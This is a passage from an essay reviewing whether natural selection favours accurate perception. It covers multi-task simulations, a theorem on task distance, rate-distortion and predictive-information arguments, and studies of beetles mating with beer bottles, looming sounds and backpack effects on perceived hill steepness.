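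A small invented example shows why an even split can do well. It has three equally common tasks, whose payoffs peak at levels 3, 6 and 9 respectively. Each payoff is 5 at its peak and falls by 1 for each level away from it until it reaches 0. The "middle" encoding shows levels 4 to 8 as green and the rest as red. The "split" encoding shows levels 1 to 5 as red and 6 to 11 as green. The table gives the average payoff of the better colour in each task.

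| Peak of the task | Middle encoding | Split encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Level 6 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Level 9 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Average | 2.6 | 3.3 |

The middle encoding is better for an animal whose only task is the one that peaks at level 6. In the other two tasks, red and green are worth exactly the same under this encoding, so seeing the colour doesn't help the animal choose. The split encoding is mediocre in the task that peaks at level 6 but good in the other two.

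The average of the three payoff functions also peaks at level 6, so an encoding tuned to average payoff would mark out the middle of the scale and do badly. Berke and colleagues object more generally to the idea that perception is tuned to the average of all an animal's payoffs, because an animal running from a predator benefits from what an object is worth at that moment, not from its average worth over a lifetime.

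In another 9,000 runs, Berke and colleagues used only two tasks and varied the overlap between them, meaning the area that the two payoff curves share. When the curves overlapped almost completely, 90% of runs ended with a non-veridical encoding. At an overlap of about a half, 91% ended with a veridical one, and at about a tenth, all runs did. The difference between tasks seems to matter more than their number. These percentages can't be compared directly with those for many tasks, because these runs used broader payoff curves on average and lasted 500 generations instead of 1,500.

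Hoffman had already considered several payoffs in a 2012 paper with Singh, which Berke and colleagues quote. The two saw "no principled reason why" more fitness functions should produce accurate perception, but left the question open until someone had built detailed models. The simulations provide a reason, at least for payoffs that change gradually. If two neighbouring levels are worth about the same in every task, an animal loses little by confusing them, while levels far apart are likely to differ in value in some task. Berke and colleagues accept that this reason does not hold if payoffs vary randomly from level to level, and they expect no encoding to have an advantage in that case.

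They also point out that an animal with more perceptual dimensions than tasks could devote one dimension to each task and tune it to that task's payoff. The result therefore requires more tasks than dimensions. They suggest that the interface theory may suit a dung beetle, which perhaps has a single use for its ball of dung, but not human beings, who can see a branch as a weapon, firewood or a fishing rod.

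### Whether goals change what an animal sees

An animal could avoid the compromise if it saw the world differently for each goal. In the three-task example, it could see levels 1 to 5 in one colour during the task that peaks at 3, levels 4 to 8 during the task that peaks at 6, and levels 7 to 11 during the task that peaks at 9. The levels seen in that colour would be worth 3.8 on average in each task, compared with 3.3 for the split encoding. Each of these temporary encodings would be an interface, and the many-task argument for accuracy would fail.

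Berke and colleagues therefore assume that perception is cognitively impenetrable, meaning that goals and beliefs don't alter how the senses turn a stimulus into a percept. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the usual example, one of two equal lines looks longer because of the arrowheads at its ends, even to someone who has just measured both. Goals can still change what the animal does about a percept, as they do in the simulations.

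Another argument for accurate perception is that an animal can't know in advance which situation it will be in, so distorting perception to suit one goal puts others at risk. If a heavy backpack made hills look steeper, for example, it might usefully discourage the wearer from a tiring climb. But the same distortion could be fatal in a flood, when the wearer has to judge correctly which hills offer safety.

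In 1999, Bhalla and Proffitt reported that people wearing heavy backpacks judged hills to be steeper. Ten years later, Durgin and colleagues found that the effect vanished when they gave people another explanation for the backpack, which suggests that the original participants had guessed the experiment's purpose and answered accordingly. Berke and colleagues say that hundreds of studies have reported goals or beliefs influencing perception, but that later work has often traced such effects to something else. Some experiments compared pictures that differed in brightness or another low-level feature, and others measured memory or judgement rather than perception.

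Brian Scholl, one of Berke's co-authors, is a leading defender of impenetrability, and his 2016 review of the evidence with Chaz Firestone drew many vigorous objections. *How radical is perceptual malleability?* (2023), a reply to commentators on the book *Thinking and Perceiving*, takes the other side. It discusses the case for abandoning modularity, the view that the mind contains separate units, such as a visual system that works without help from the rest. Its main topics include perceptual learning and expertise. Berke and colleagues call the dispute deeply controversial, and their own argument is conditional on impenetrability.

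The condition may not need to be as strict as the word suggests. A birdwatcher who learns over several years to see differences between similar warblers has changed how she perceives, but she keeps the new distinctions when she stops to look for lunch. To have a separate interface for each goal, she would need her perception to change as fast as her goals do, within seconds, and then change back, which slow learning doesn't allow.

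Attention is a harder case because it can shift in a moment and, as Berke and colleagues allow, goals can direct it to some properties more than to others. If an animal that wants firewood takes in only a branch's dryness, and one that wants a weapon takes in only its weight, their goals partly determine the encoding. Still, attention usually selects from distinctions that the senses can already make. An animal that saw levels 1 and 11 in the same colour couldn't tell them apart by attending harder. So the senses would still need to make all the distinctions that the various goals require.

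### Order and the number of percepts

The models change different assumptions, and the perceivers that do well in them are accurate in different senses.

| Argument or model | What it adds | What the better perceiver preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson | Opposite remedies for too little and too much | Which side of the ideal the quantity is on |
| Martínez | A second sense that changes what an odour is worth | The difference between low and high odours, and in his version their order |
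| Angelucci and colleagues | Payoffs and surroundings that change | Information about many features of the environment |
| Berke and colleagues | Many tasks for one fixed encoding | Order, with one unbroken range for each percept |

None of these perceivers is veridical in the strongest senses. The winners in Berke and colleagues' simulations see two colours where the world has 11 levels, so they lose most distinctions, including many that some task depends on, and fall short even of Dalla Riva's ecological veridicality. None of the models tests whether perception preserves the geometry of space, the kind of accuracy Worden thinks animals need to control their limbs.

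Perceptions that preserve order win in the many-task simulations partly because colours are scarce. With two colours for 11 levels, an agent has to confuse some levels with others, and it loses least by confusing neighbours. If it had 11 colours, it could give each level its own in about 40 million ways. All of them would earn the same payoff, because the agent works out the value of each colour separately, without using the order of the levels.

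Something else would have to make order useful to an animal with plenty of percepts. Order may allow the animal to use a simpler rule. Martínez's receiver takes the lowest colour on dark bark and the highest on light bark, a very short rule that works only if the colours have an order. Order may also help with learning. Berke and colleagues' agents know their payoffs, but an animal that doesn't yet know its own could apply what it has learned about one level to the levels next to it, provided that its percepts show which levels those are.

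## How tasks and capacity decide what is worth representing

An animal that uses the same senses for many purposes can't tune them perfectly to each one. In *Computational evolutionary perception*, Hoffman and Singh (2012) considered two ways species might adapt to this, by evolving a separate encoding for each kind of action or one encoding that serves several. They thought that separate encodings would become impractical as actions multiplied, and that a single encoding for everything was extremely unlikely. They expected a few encodings, each serving a group of actions with similar payoffs.

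They doubted that serving more payoff functions would make an encoding more accurate, because they saw such an encoding as a compromise, like a straight line fitted to scattered points.

An encoding can carry information about payoff without helping an animal estimate the true state of the world, and vice versa. In one example, a resource ranges from 0 to 100, and payoff peaks at 25 and 75 and is lowest at 0, 50 and 100. An ordered encoding that divides the range into four equal bands, each seen as a different colour, indicates the quantity but is useless for choosing, because all four colours have the same average payoff. An encoding tuned to payoff guides choices well, but the best estimate of the quantity is 50 whichever colour the animal sees.

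States with the same payoff under one payoff function can have different payoffs under a second. In the earlier example of two peaks, the quantities 10, 40, 60 and 90 are all worth the same for the animal's first need. If the animal also had a need whose payoff rises with the quantity, it would have a reason to tell them apart.

### When a task separates two states

Dalla Riva turns this reasoning into a theorem in a March 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In his model, a task assigns a number to every world state, such as the payoff of eating what is there. The perceiver receives a percept, knows which task it faces and has to estimate the number. Its best estimate is the average of the task's numbers, weighted by how probable each world state is given the percept. The encoding stays the same for every task, as in Berke and colleagues' simulations, but the perceiver can use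 a different response rule for each.

The theorem depends on the task distance between two states. To calculate it, take the difference between the two states' numbers in each task, square it, and average the squares over the task distribution:

σ²(*w*₁, *w*₂) = average over tasks *f* of (*f*(*w*₁) − *f*(*w*₂))².

Tasks that arise often or matter a lot count for more in this average. If the distance is above zero, the tasks separate the two states. If it is zero, the difference between the states doesn't matter in any task the perceiver faces, except tasks so rare that they have no weight.

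Suppose the world has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. One task is to report the first digit and the other is to report the second, and each comes up half the time. States 00 and 01 call for different answers only in the second task, so the distance between them is (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2. States 00 and 11 call for different answers in both tasks, so the distance between them is 1.

If all four states produce the same percept, the best estimate of either digit is 1/2, which is always off by 1/2, so the average squared error is 1/4. With two percepts, the perceiver can use one for 00 and 01 and the other for 10 and 11. It then always reports the first digit correctly, but its squared error on the second is still 1/4, so the average over the two digits is 1/8. The table gives the best result for each number of percepts.

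| Percepts | A best grouping of the states | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four together | 1/4 |
| 2 | 00 with 01, and 10 with 11 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 00 with 01, the others separate | 1/16 |
| 4 | All separate | 0 |

Two percepts can also be no better than one. If 00 shares a percept with 11, and 01 shares one with 10, the perceiver knows whether the two digits match but not what either digit is, so its error is still 1/4.

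If the only task is to report the first digit, the distance between 00 and 01 is zero, as is the distance between 10 and 11. Two percepts are then enough for perfect performance.

Dalla Riva proves that, in general, an encoding has zero error exactly when any two states that share a percept have a task distance of zero. These are the ecologically veridical encodings. For any one task, the squared error on a percept is the variance of the task's numbers among the states that share the percept. This variance is zero only if the numbers are all equal, and that must hold for every task that carries weight. Zero error therefore requires at least as many percepts as there are groups of states that no task separates.

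Adding a task can split these groups but never merge them, because a distance above zero stays above zero when the average includes another task. In this model, the answer to Hoffman and Singh's question is that adding goals never reduces the number of distinctions needed for perfect performance, and often increases it.

The four-state example shows where their picture of a compromise goes wrong. If the perceiver tuned its percepts to the average of the two tasks, 00 would be worth 0, 11 would be worth 1, and 01 and 10 would both be worth 1/2. The perceiver would therefore give 01 and 10 the same percept, although they need opposite answers in both tasks. The error would be 1/8, twice that of the best encoding with three percepts, and a fourth percept wouldn't help because the average takes only three values. As in the earlier three-task example, tuning percepts to the average payoff hides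 what the perceiver needs to know for each task.

The separate encodings that Hoffman and Singh also considered make little difference here. An animal with one two-percept encoding for the first digit and another for the second still has enough information from the two together to tell all four states apart, although no single percept distinguishes them all.

### Which distinctions come first

An animal with too few percepts has to confuse some states that its tasks separate. Dalla Riva's formula gives the loss from each such merger. If two states have prior probabilities π₁ and π₂, putting them together under one percept adds

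π₁π₂/(π₁ + π₂) × σ²

to the average error. In the example, merging 00 and 01 adds (1/16)/(1/2) × 1/2 = 1/16, as in the table. The formula also shows why a rare state can lose its own percept. If one state has a probability of 0.001 and another 0.5, merging them adds only about a thousandth of their distance. A rare predator would need a large distance from harmless things to earn a percept of its own, which it presumably has.

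The weights of the tasks also matter. If reporting the first digit made up nine tenths of the tasks, a perceiver with two percepts would have an error of 1/40 if it kept the first digit and 9/40 if it kept the second. Dalla Riva gives the example of a bird of prey that sees movement in fine detail but the texture of still objects poorly. He counts this as accuracy relative to the bird's tasks, not as a distortion.

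His simulations support this prediction only weakly. As he raised the weight of one group of tasks from equal to a hundred times that of another, the states that mattered for the more heavily weighted tasks tended to gain percepts. But the effect was small, and the error bars overlapped at most points.

The model also defines what a task requires more strictly than many animals would need. Suppose one fruit is worth 5 and another 7, and an animal meets them one at a time and either eats them or walks on. It should eat both, so it loses nothing by confusing them. Dalla Riva's perceiver has to estimate the payoff itself, so confusing them leads to an error on both. Telling the fruits apart becomes useful to the animal if it sometimes has to choose between them.

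### Accurate encodings in a simulated population

Evolution may be unable to reach the best encoding, so Dalla Riva also models a population whose encodings mutate and whose members reproduce more if their error is lower. He proves that, in the limit of a very large population, the population settles around the best encoding that mutation can reach from its starting point, provided that one reachable region of encodings clearly beats the others. If no chain of viable mutations leads to the best encoding overall, the population never reaches it. In an exact calculation that left out chance and used four states, at least 93% of the population ended up with ecologically veridical encodings when there were enough percepts.

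He then simulated 500 agents in a world of 11 states, with 11 percepts available, so that perfect accuracy was possible. Each run lasted 5,000 generations with 50 tasks per generation, and he repeated each condition 30 times. The six families of tasks differed in how well they separated the states. In four of them, every state had several features and each task weighted the features at random. In one of these four, the weights varied equally in all directions, while in the other three they varied up to 1,000 times more in some directions than in others. The remaining two families used single-peaked payoff curves like those of Berke and colleagues.

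| Family of tasks | Distance between the closest two states | Agents that kept all 11 states distinct |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, equal variation | 1.0 | About 65% |
| Random weights, 10 to 1 | 0.22 | About 15% |
| Broad single-peaked curves | 0.05 | Near zero |
| Random weights, 100 to 1 | 0.03 | Near zero |
| Narrow single-peaked curves | 0.01 | Near zero |
| Random weights, 1,000 to 1 | 0.003 | Near zero |

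A randomly chosen encoding would keep all 11 states distinct about once in 7,000 tries, so 65% is a strong effect of selection, and even 15% is far above chance. But all six families separate all the states, and according to the theorem the fully accurate encoding is the best in each. In four of the six, selection produced that encoding in no more than a handful of agents.

This happens because mutation makes some offspring lose a distinction in every generation, and selection can remove them only if the loss lowers their fitness enough. Dalla Riva estimates that it does when the two states are more than about 0.48 apart. The estimate is rough, since the second family's closest pair is much less than 0.48 apart and some of that family's agents still kept every distinction. The number of tasks per generation hardly affected the outcome.

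This last result qualifies the idea that an animal sees more accurately because it does more things. Dalla Riva proves that if payoffs vary over a continuous range without exact ties, a single task almost certainly separates every state from every other. Adding tasks then creates no new separations, but it can change the distances between states. If two states have almost the same payoffs in each of ten tasks, those ten tasks protect the distinction between them no better than one would.

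### Why low error does not prove accuracy

Average error was low in all six families, between about 0.01 and 0.05. It was highest in the family with the most accurate agents and lowest in the families with the least accurate agents.

Two invented populations show how this can happen. Each agent faces 11 equally likely states, so merging two of them adds 1/22 of their task distance to its error. In the first population, 65% of the agents keep every distinction and 35% merge two states that are 1 apart. The agents that merge states each have an error of about 0.045, so the population's average is about 0.016. In the second population, every agent merges three separate pairs of states, each pair only 0.01 apart. The average error is about 0.0014, less than a tenth of the first population's, even though no agent is fully accurate.

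Good performance therefore shows that a perceiver keeps the distinctions that matter most in its tasks. It provides very little evidence about whether the perceiver keeps distinctions that matter slightly, and none about whether it keeps those that don't matter. An investigator has to look at the encoding itself to find out.

With one task, an encoding that keeps every state distinct has zero error, and so does a payoff-tuned one. Dalla Riva's model, unlike Mark and colleagues' games, does not penalise extra percepts, so whether the payoff-tuned encoding spreads depends on which mutations are available and on chance.

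### Distinctions without resemblance

Ecological veridicality concerns only which states share a percept. Dalla Riva proves that relabelling the percepts leaves the error unchanged, and his claim that the best encoding is unique holds only if encodings that differ just in their labels count as the same. There are about 40 million equally good ways to give each of 11 states its own percept, and only two of them arrange the percepts to follow a given order of the states, one in the same direction and one in reverse.

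The theorem therefore doesn't show that percepts resemble the world, or even that they preserve order. Like the Fitness Beats Truth theorem, it leaves open whether perceivers use the right vocabulary.

Hoffman could also accept the result for another reason. The theorem treats two states as different only if their payoffs differ in some task. In the example, one can read the percept for state 10 as "the first digit is 1 and the second is 0", which describes the world, or equally as "answering 1 pays in the first task and answering 0 pays in the second", which lists payoffs. The coarsest encoding with zero error encodes exactly the full list of payoffs, one for each task. Hoffman and Singh already describe objects as an effective code for expected fitness, and that description can include a code for many payoffs at once.

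But they can't conclude that perception tuned to payoff is uninformative about the world. Two states rarely match on every payoff in a long and varied list, as the earlier calculation with random payoffs showed, so an encoding of the list also encodes the states.

Barton Anderson, whom Dalla Riva quotes, suggests judging the accuracy of perception by whether it groups things the same way as some other procedure, such as a measuring instrument. This avoids comparing percepts with a world nobody can inspect. Dalla Riva treats an animal's tasks as the other procedure. A bat and a monkey in the same forest have different tasks, so they may group the same things differently and both be accurate by this standard, and neither has special access to reality.

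Under the theorem, animals represent the differences that matter to them, which will seem circular to some readers. Dalla Riva replies that whether the tasks separate two states is a fact about the animal's surroundings, which one can investigate before looking at its perception. That is a fair answer in principle, but he doesn't carry out this investigation for any real animal, and listing all of a species' tasks with their weights would be very difficult. He also notes that animals partly create their own tasks by changing their surroundings, so the task distribution may shift as perception evolves.

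### Whether more information can be harmful

Because an animal can ignore distinctions it doesn't need, adding distinctions to an encoding never lowers the best payoff the animal can get. This assumes that the extra information requires no extra resources and that the animal uses the best available response rule. The statistician David Blackwell developed the general theory of such comparisons in 1953. It also covers noisy signals, where one signal is less informative than another if it could be produced by scrambling the other.

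The converse also holds for encodings without noise. If neither of two encodings keeps all the distinctions of the other, the first merges two states that the second tells apart. A task that requires naming the second encoding's percept is then easy with the second encoding and impossible to do perfectly with the first. Likewise, a task that requires naming the first encoding's percept favours the first. Which encoding is better therefore depends on the tasks.

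Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues checked every case in a world small enough to list completely. It has the four states used above and three tasks: to report the first digit, to report the second, and to say whether the digits differ. There are 15 ways to group four states. The table shows four of these groupings, with the information each retains about the state and the highest share of correct answers it allows.

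| Grouping | Bits retained | First digit | Second digit | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 alone, the others together | 0.81 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 00 with 01, and 10 with 11 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 00 with 10, the others separate | 1.5 | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| All separate | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 1-bit grouping does better than the 1.5-bit grouping at reporting the first digit and worse at the other two tasks. This is expected, because neither grouping keeps all the distinctions the other makes.

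Counting each task separately, there are 135 cases in which one of the 15 groupings refines another. The finer grouping allowed more correct answers in 90 cases and the same number in 45.

Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues also compared every pair of groupings on each task and on every equally weighted mixture of tasks, making 735 comparisons. The grouping with more information did better in 296 and the one with less did better in 60, which is the 8.2% given earlier. The two performed equally well despite retaining different amounts of information in 211, and they retained the same amount in the remaining 168. These figures come from one tiny world with perfectly balanced tasks, so they don't indicate how often less information is better in nature. They show that a perceiver with less information can do better even when information carries no penalty, provided that it keeps better-chosen distinctions.

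Their mixtures of tasks differ from Dalla Riva's in a way that matters for Hoffman and Singh's question. In the census, the animal must use one response rule for every task in a mixture, as if it couldn't tell which task it faced. When the first-digit and second-digit tasks are equally common, even an animal that distinguishes all four states can answer at most 75% correctly, because 01 and 10 require opposite answers in the two tasks. Two percepts are enough to reach that limit. If the animal can change its response rule with the task, two percepts still allow 75%, but three allow 87.5% and four allow 100%.

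So the compromise that Hoffman and Singh described is the right model for an animal with one fixed response to each percept. Such an animal can do no better than follow the average payoff, and it gains nothing from distinctions that are lost in the average. Having more goals makes detailed perception worthwhile only if the animal can also respond to the same percept in different ways. An animal that sees all four states but applies its rule for the first digit to the second-digit task is right only half the time, no better than guessing.

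A penalty for information can reverse the ranking even of a grouping and its refinement. Suppose the task is to report the first digit, a perfect record scores 1, and each bit of information lowers the score by 0.4. Seeing nothing scores 0.5. The 0.81-bit grouping in the table scores 0.75 − 0.32 = 0.43, which is worse than blindness. The 1-bit grouping scores 0.6, but seeing all four states scores only 0.2, so with this penalty perception is better than blindness only if it represents the right bit.

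### The least information that will do

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, deals with this trade-off in general. It starts from a source, here the states of the world, and a distortion function, which measures how bad it is to represent one state as another. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the two standard problems, which are to find the smallest number of bits that keeps average distortion below a chosen level and to find the lowest distortion that a given number of bits allows.

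In *The evolution of lossy compression*, Marzen and DeDeo (2015) use a distortion function to represent the harm an animal suffers by mistaking one thing for another. This function plays the same role as Dalla Riva's task distribution. Mistaking a tiger for a bush is much worse than mistaking a bush for a tiger. Mistaking a tiger for a lion may not matter at all, so an efficient animal could use one percept for both.

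Marzen and DeDeo ask how much capacity an animal needs as its world becomes more complex. They assign a random level of harm to each way of mistaking one state of the world for another, so some mistakes are nearly harmless and others are serious. Then they increase the number of states and calculate how many bits the best encoding needs.

If the animal tolerates a little error, the number of percepts it needs stops growing with the number of states in the world. Suppose it accepts an average harm of 1% of what it would suffer by guessing. With one of the paper's random distributions, about 1% of all states are acceptable substitutes for any given state. A world of 1,000 states contains about 10 substitutes for each, and a world of 100,000 states contains about 1,000. In both worlds, about 100 percepts (6.6 bits) are enough. Tolerating only 0.1% raises the limit to about 1,000 percepts (10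 bits). These are upper limits, and the best encodings in the paper's simulations needed far fewer percepts. At the 1% level, an environment with hundreds of states compressed to a few dozen percepts.

The result changes if every confusion does at least some minimum harm. To keep its average harm below that minimum, an animal can no longer rely on substitutes and must identify most states correctly, so the capacity it needs grows with the number of states. If it aims for half the minimum, it needs at least as many percepts as the square root of the number of states, which means 10 for 100 states, 100 for 10,000 and 1,000 for a million.

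Marzen and DeDeo draw an evolutionary prediction from this. Selection favours more efficient information processing, which lets an animal make finer distinctions. Distinctions become finer until average harm falls to about the least harm a single confusion can cause. Beyond that point, maintaining the same accuracy takes more resources whenever the world becomes more complex, and the best strategy is to tolerate slightly more error. If complexity rises faster than efficiency improves, animals should end up close to the threshold, just able to make the finest distinctions that affect them. Marzen and DeDeo call this "poised perception".

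The prediction requires that the minimum harm from confusing two states stays the same as the world grows more complex, which seems more plausible for some kinds of complexity than for others. If the world gains more kinds of poisonous berry, each confusion may still do real harm. If a quantity of water is divided into ever smaller units, neighbouring states become almost identical in value and the minimum harm falls towards zero. Ten equal bands represent a scale from 0 to 100 to within 5 units, whether the scale is divided into a hundred states or a million. An animal in that position never reaches the threshold, and its perception can stay coarse without much loss.

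Accuracy in this theory again means keeping useful distinctions. Because Marzen and DeDeo assign harms at random, the states that share a percept in their model may have nothing in common except that confusing them is harmless. Merged states will be neighbours only if neighbouring states are the ones that are safe to confuse, as with water. The number of bits is a minimum for any mechanism, and real nervous systems probably use more.

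### Keeping what helps to predict

Most of an animal's actions benefit it later, so it needs to know what is about to happen. In *Predictability, Complexity, and Learning* (2001), William Bialek, Ilya Nemenman and Naftali Tishby measure how much of the past is useful for this. Their measure, predictive information, is the mutual information between the past and the future of a series of observations, or the number of bits by which knowing the past reduces uncertainty about the future.

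Predictive information grows more slowly than the record of the past, so the longer an observer watches, the smaller the fraction of its observations that helps it to predict.

Suppose an animal opens nuts, some sound and some rotten. The share of sound nuts is fixed but unknown, and any share is equally likely beforehand. After 1,000 nuts, a complete record of which were sound contains about 726 bits. Their order does not help predict the next nut, so the animal can discard everything except how many were sound. That number carries only about 4.4 bits of information about all future nuts. After a million nuts, the record is about a thousand times as long, but the predictive information has risen only to about 9.4 bits. In general, if the future depends on *K* unknown quantities of this kind, predictive information grows roughly as *K*/2 times the logarithm of the number of observations.

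This gives a formal case, without mentioning payoffs, for discarding most of what the senses deliver. It also gives a reason to keep some accurate information about the world. The share of sound nuts is a stable fact about the animal's surroundings, and a good predictor has to track it or something equivalent.

The encoding that best predicts the future can still differ from the one that gives the highest payoff. In the four-state world, suppose the first digit stays the same from one moment to the next 90% of the time, while the second changes at random. The present state then carries about 0.53 bits of information about the next one, all of it in the first digit. An encoding designed only for prediction would drop the second digit, even if the animal's next meal depended on acting on it immediately. It could also keep information the animal doesn't need. The phases of the moon are highly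 predictable, so an encoding that kept all predictive information would include them, but one tuned to tasks would include them only if the species' feeding, breeding or safety depended on tides or moonlight.

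## What studies of animals and people show

If selection preserves only the distinctions that matter in an animal's tasks, animals should perceive some things accurately and others inaccurately. Observations and experiments fit this prediction fairly well. But when an animal or a person makes a mistake, it is often hard to tell whether they misperceived something or perceived it correctly and responded badly, or just cautiously.

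### Beetles on beer bottles

In Western Australia, Gwynne and Rentz found male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), they suggest that the males responded to the colour of the bottles and to the light reflecting from small bumps on the glass. Female jewel beetles are brown and shiny like the bottles, and the dimples on their wing covers reflect light in a similar way. A wine bottle attracted no beetles.

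Gwynne and Rentz then put four of the beer bottles on open ground. Beetles landed on two of them within 30 minutes, and six males mounted the bottles in all, according to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013). None left until the researchers removed them. Another male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals. KUNC adds that brewers later removed the bumps to save the beetles, but Gwynne says in Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* that he and Rentz have not been able to verify this.

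Hoffman cites the beetles as an example of an interface that worked until their environment changed. On his account, the males had a simple trick for finding females and never perceived them as they are. Gwynne offers a plausible explanation for the trick, proposing that males evolved to prefer the largest brown female they could find because larger females carry more eggs.

However, the bottle is large, brown, shiny and bumpy, and the male may have perceived all of this correctly. His mistake may have been to treat anything with those properties as a mate. Gwynne and Rentz saw only what the beetles did, so their observation can't show whether the male misperceived the bottle or perceived it correctly and responded wrongly.

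The beetle's mistake also doesn't settle the dispute between Hoffman and his critics. Before people littered the beetle's habitat with bottles, a male could presumably find females reliably by looking for something large, brown and dimpled. Someone who thinks that selection favours accurate perception would still expect mistakes about objects that the beetle's ancestors never encountered. Evidence against accuracy would have to come from the environment in which the beetle evolved, for example if males there often mistook stones for females.

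Artificial stimuli can trigger a behaviour more strongly than natural ones. A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent then brings up food. Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported in 1950 that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands near its tip than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call an object like the rod a supernormal stimulus. The chicks were wrong about which object would feed them, but they must have perceived a difference between the two, or they would have pecked at both equally.

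### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Gwynne suggests that male beetles also make such mistakes because sperm takes few resources to produce, so an occasional wasted mating does a male little harm. Error management theory, which Martie Haselton developed with David Buss and Daniel Nettle, generalises this reasoning. When a judgement is uncertain and affects fitness, and one kind of error reduces fitness much more than the other, selection should favour a bias towards the less harmful error.

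Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, use the example of a woman who sees something long, dark and thin on a forest path, which could be a snake or a stick. Suppose she loses 100 units of fitness if she treats a snake as a stick, and 1 unit if she treats a stick as a snake and makes a needless detour. If the chance of a snake is 5%, she loses an average of 0.05 × 100 = 5 units by walking on and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 units by making the detour. She should make the detour, although it will be unnecessary 95% of the time. The same is true whenever the chance of a snake is above 1 in 101, or about 1%.

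This woman's perception is accurate, because she rightly believes that the object is probably a stick. A second woman might behave the same way because her visual system makes sticks look like snakes. The same glimpse leaves her 60% sure that she sees a snake, and she makes a detour whenever a snake seems more likely than not. An observer watching them couldn't tell whose perception was biased.

One could tell them apart by changing the consequences of being right or wrong. If both women got a dollar for naming the object correctly, the first would say "stick" and the second would say "snake".

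The difference also matters for evolution, because caution in both perception and choice can make an animal too cautious. Suppose the real chance of a snake is 0.5%. Walking on then means an average loss of 0.5 units and a detour means 0.995, so the first woman walks on. If her perception inflated the chance to 5%, it would exceed her 1% threshold and she would make the detour, about doubling her average loss. A biased percept therefore helps mainly an animal whose decisions don't already allow for the losses from errors.

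Efferson and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people made choices with equal or unequal error costs. As expected, unequal costs made people commit the less costly error more often. The researchers also tried to trigger a supposed human bias towards detecting agents, such as people or spirits, where there are none, but this had no detectable effect on choices. One failed attempt doesn't show that the bias is absent, but people can clearly be cautious without it.

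### Approaching sounds

The psychologist John Neuhoff has studied what may be the best-known candidate for a protective bias in perception. People tend to judge that an approaching sound has reached them while it is still some distance away. Neuhoff argues that this error gives them extra time to get out of the way. The bias is larger in weaker, less fit people, who would need more time. Rhesus monkeys also respond differently to approaching and receding sounds.

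Neuhoff (2016), in *Looming sounds are perceived as faster than receding sounds*, tested whether the bias extends to speed. Listeners wore headphones and heard a simulated sound source move towards or away from them at 15, 20 or 25 metres per second, then typed in their estimate of its speed. In the first experiment, 77 people heard sounds moving in both directions. In the second, each of 200 people heard only one direction, which made the experiment's purpose harder to guess.

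Merz, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *No error on the side of safety*, used a more direct method. Their listeners heard a tone get louder, as if approaching, or quieter, as if receding. A quarter of a second later, they heard a steady tone and judged whether it was as loud as the first tone at its end. If people hear an approaching object as closer than it is, they should accept a steady tone that is slightly too loud. The researchers scored errors from −1 to +1, with positive scores for errors in the direction the loudness had been changing. In the second of their two experiments, they also used tones of constant loudness to measure and subtract errors unrelated to change.

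| Experiment | Listeners | Accurate answer | Approaching | Receding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuhoff, first: speed | 77 | 44.7 mph | 39.1 mph | 32.2 mph |
| Neuhoff, second: speed | 200 | 44.7 mph | 36.3 mph | 27.6 mph |
| Merz and colleagues, second: final loudness | 32 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.41 |

(Neuhoff doesn't give a unit for these averages, but only miles per hour fits his other figures.)

Approaching sounds seemed faster than receding ones in both of Neuhoff's experiments. But listeners underestimated the speed in both directions, and their estimates for approaching sounds were more accurate. Neuhoff points out that people usually give low numbers when they estimate speed verbally, so he relies only on the difference between directions. That difference could arise because people exaggerate the speed of approaching sounds or because they underestimate the speed of receding ones.

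Merz and colleagues' results favour the second explanation, at least for loudness. Listeners judged the final loudness of approaching sounds almost exactly, but remembered receding sounds as ending louder than they had. Before the correction for general errors, none of the scores in either experiment showed the predicted shift towards greater loudness. Merz and colleagues suggest that people expect sounds to change at a certain speed, and that this expectation affects receding sounds more because people pay less attention to them. The researchers have not yet tested that part of the explanation.

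On this account, people hear approaching sounds more accurately than receding ones, as one would expect if limited capacity goes to the tasks that matter most. Neuhoff's listeners could also tell the three speeds apart when sounds approached but not when they receded.

A third group attributes part of the bias to how hearing works in general. Kolarik, Koblitz and colleagues (2026), in *A loudness model for time-varying sounds predicts asymmetries*, asked ten blindfolded people to rate how much a tone's loudness changed as it rose or fell by 15 decibels. As in Neuhoff's earlier work, people reported more change in rising tones. The researchers compared these ratings with a standard model of hearing, in which perceived loudness is a running average that takes about 22 milliseconds to respond to a rise and about 30 to respond to a fall. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings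 at 0.98 or higher, although it includes nothing about danger or approaching objects.

The correlation overstates how well the model fits, because Kolarik and colleagues used the same eight averages to choose the moment at which listeners judge the starting loudness and then to fit a line. The model also predicts only about a quarter of the difference that earlier researchers found when people judged the overall loudness of rising and falling tones. Even a perfect fit would explain only how the bias arises, and selection could still have favoured hearing that responds faster to rising sounds because approaching objects are dangerous.

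None of these experiments shows whether the bias, where it exists, lies in perception or in a cautious decision. People had no reason to be cautious, because a late answer had no worse consequences than an early one, but they might have answered cautiously out of habit. An experimenter could test this by rewarding early answers in one session and late answers in another. The bias should change with the rewards if it lies in the decision, but not if it lies in perception.

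### Whether effort makes hills look steeper

The claim that a heavy backpack makes hills look steeper would, if true, mean that perception changes with the energy an action requires. This is close to what Hoffman means by perception tuned to fitness. But the effect disappeared when people had another explanation for the backpack.

In that experiment, Durgin, Baird and colleagues (*Who Is Being Deceived?*, 2009) told one group that the backpack held equipment for monitoring their ankle muscles, and attached electrodes to their ankles to make the story convincing. The highest estimates of steepness came from participants who were not given this story, guessed that the backpack was meant to affect their judgement, and said they thought it had.

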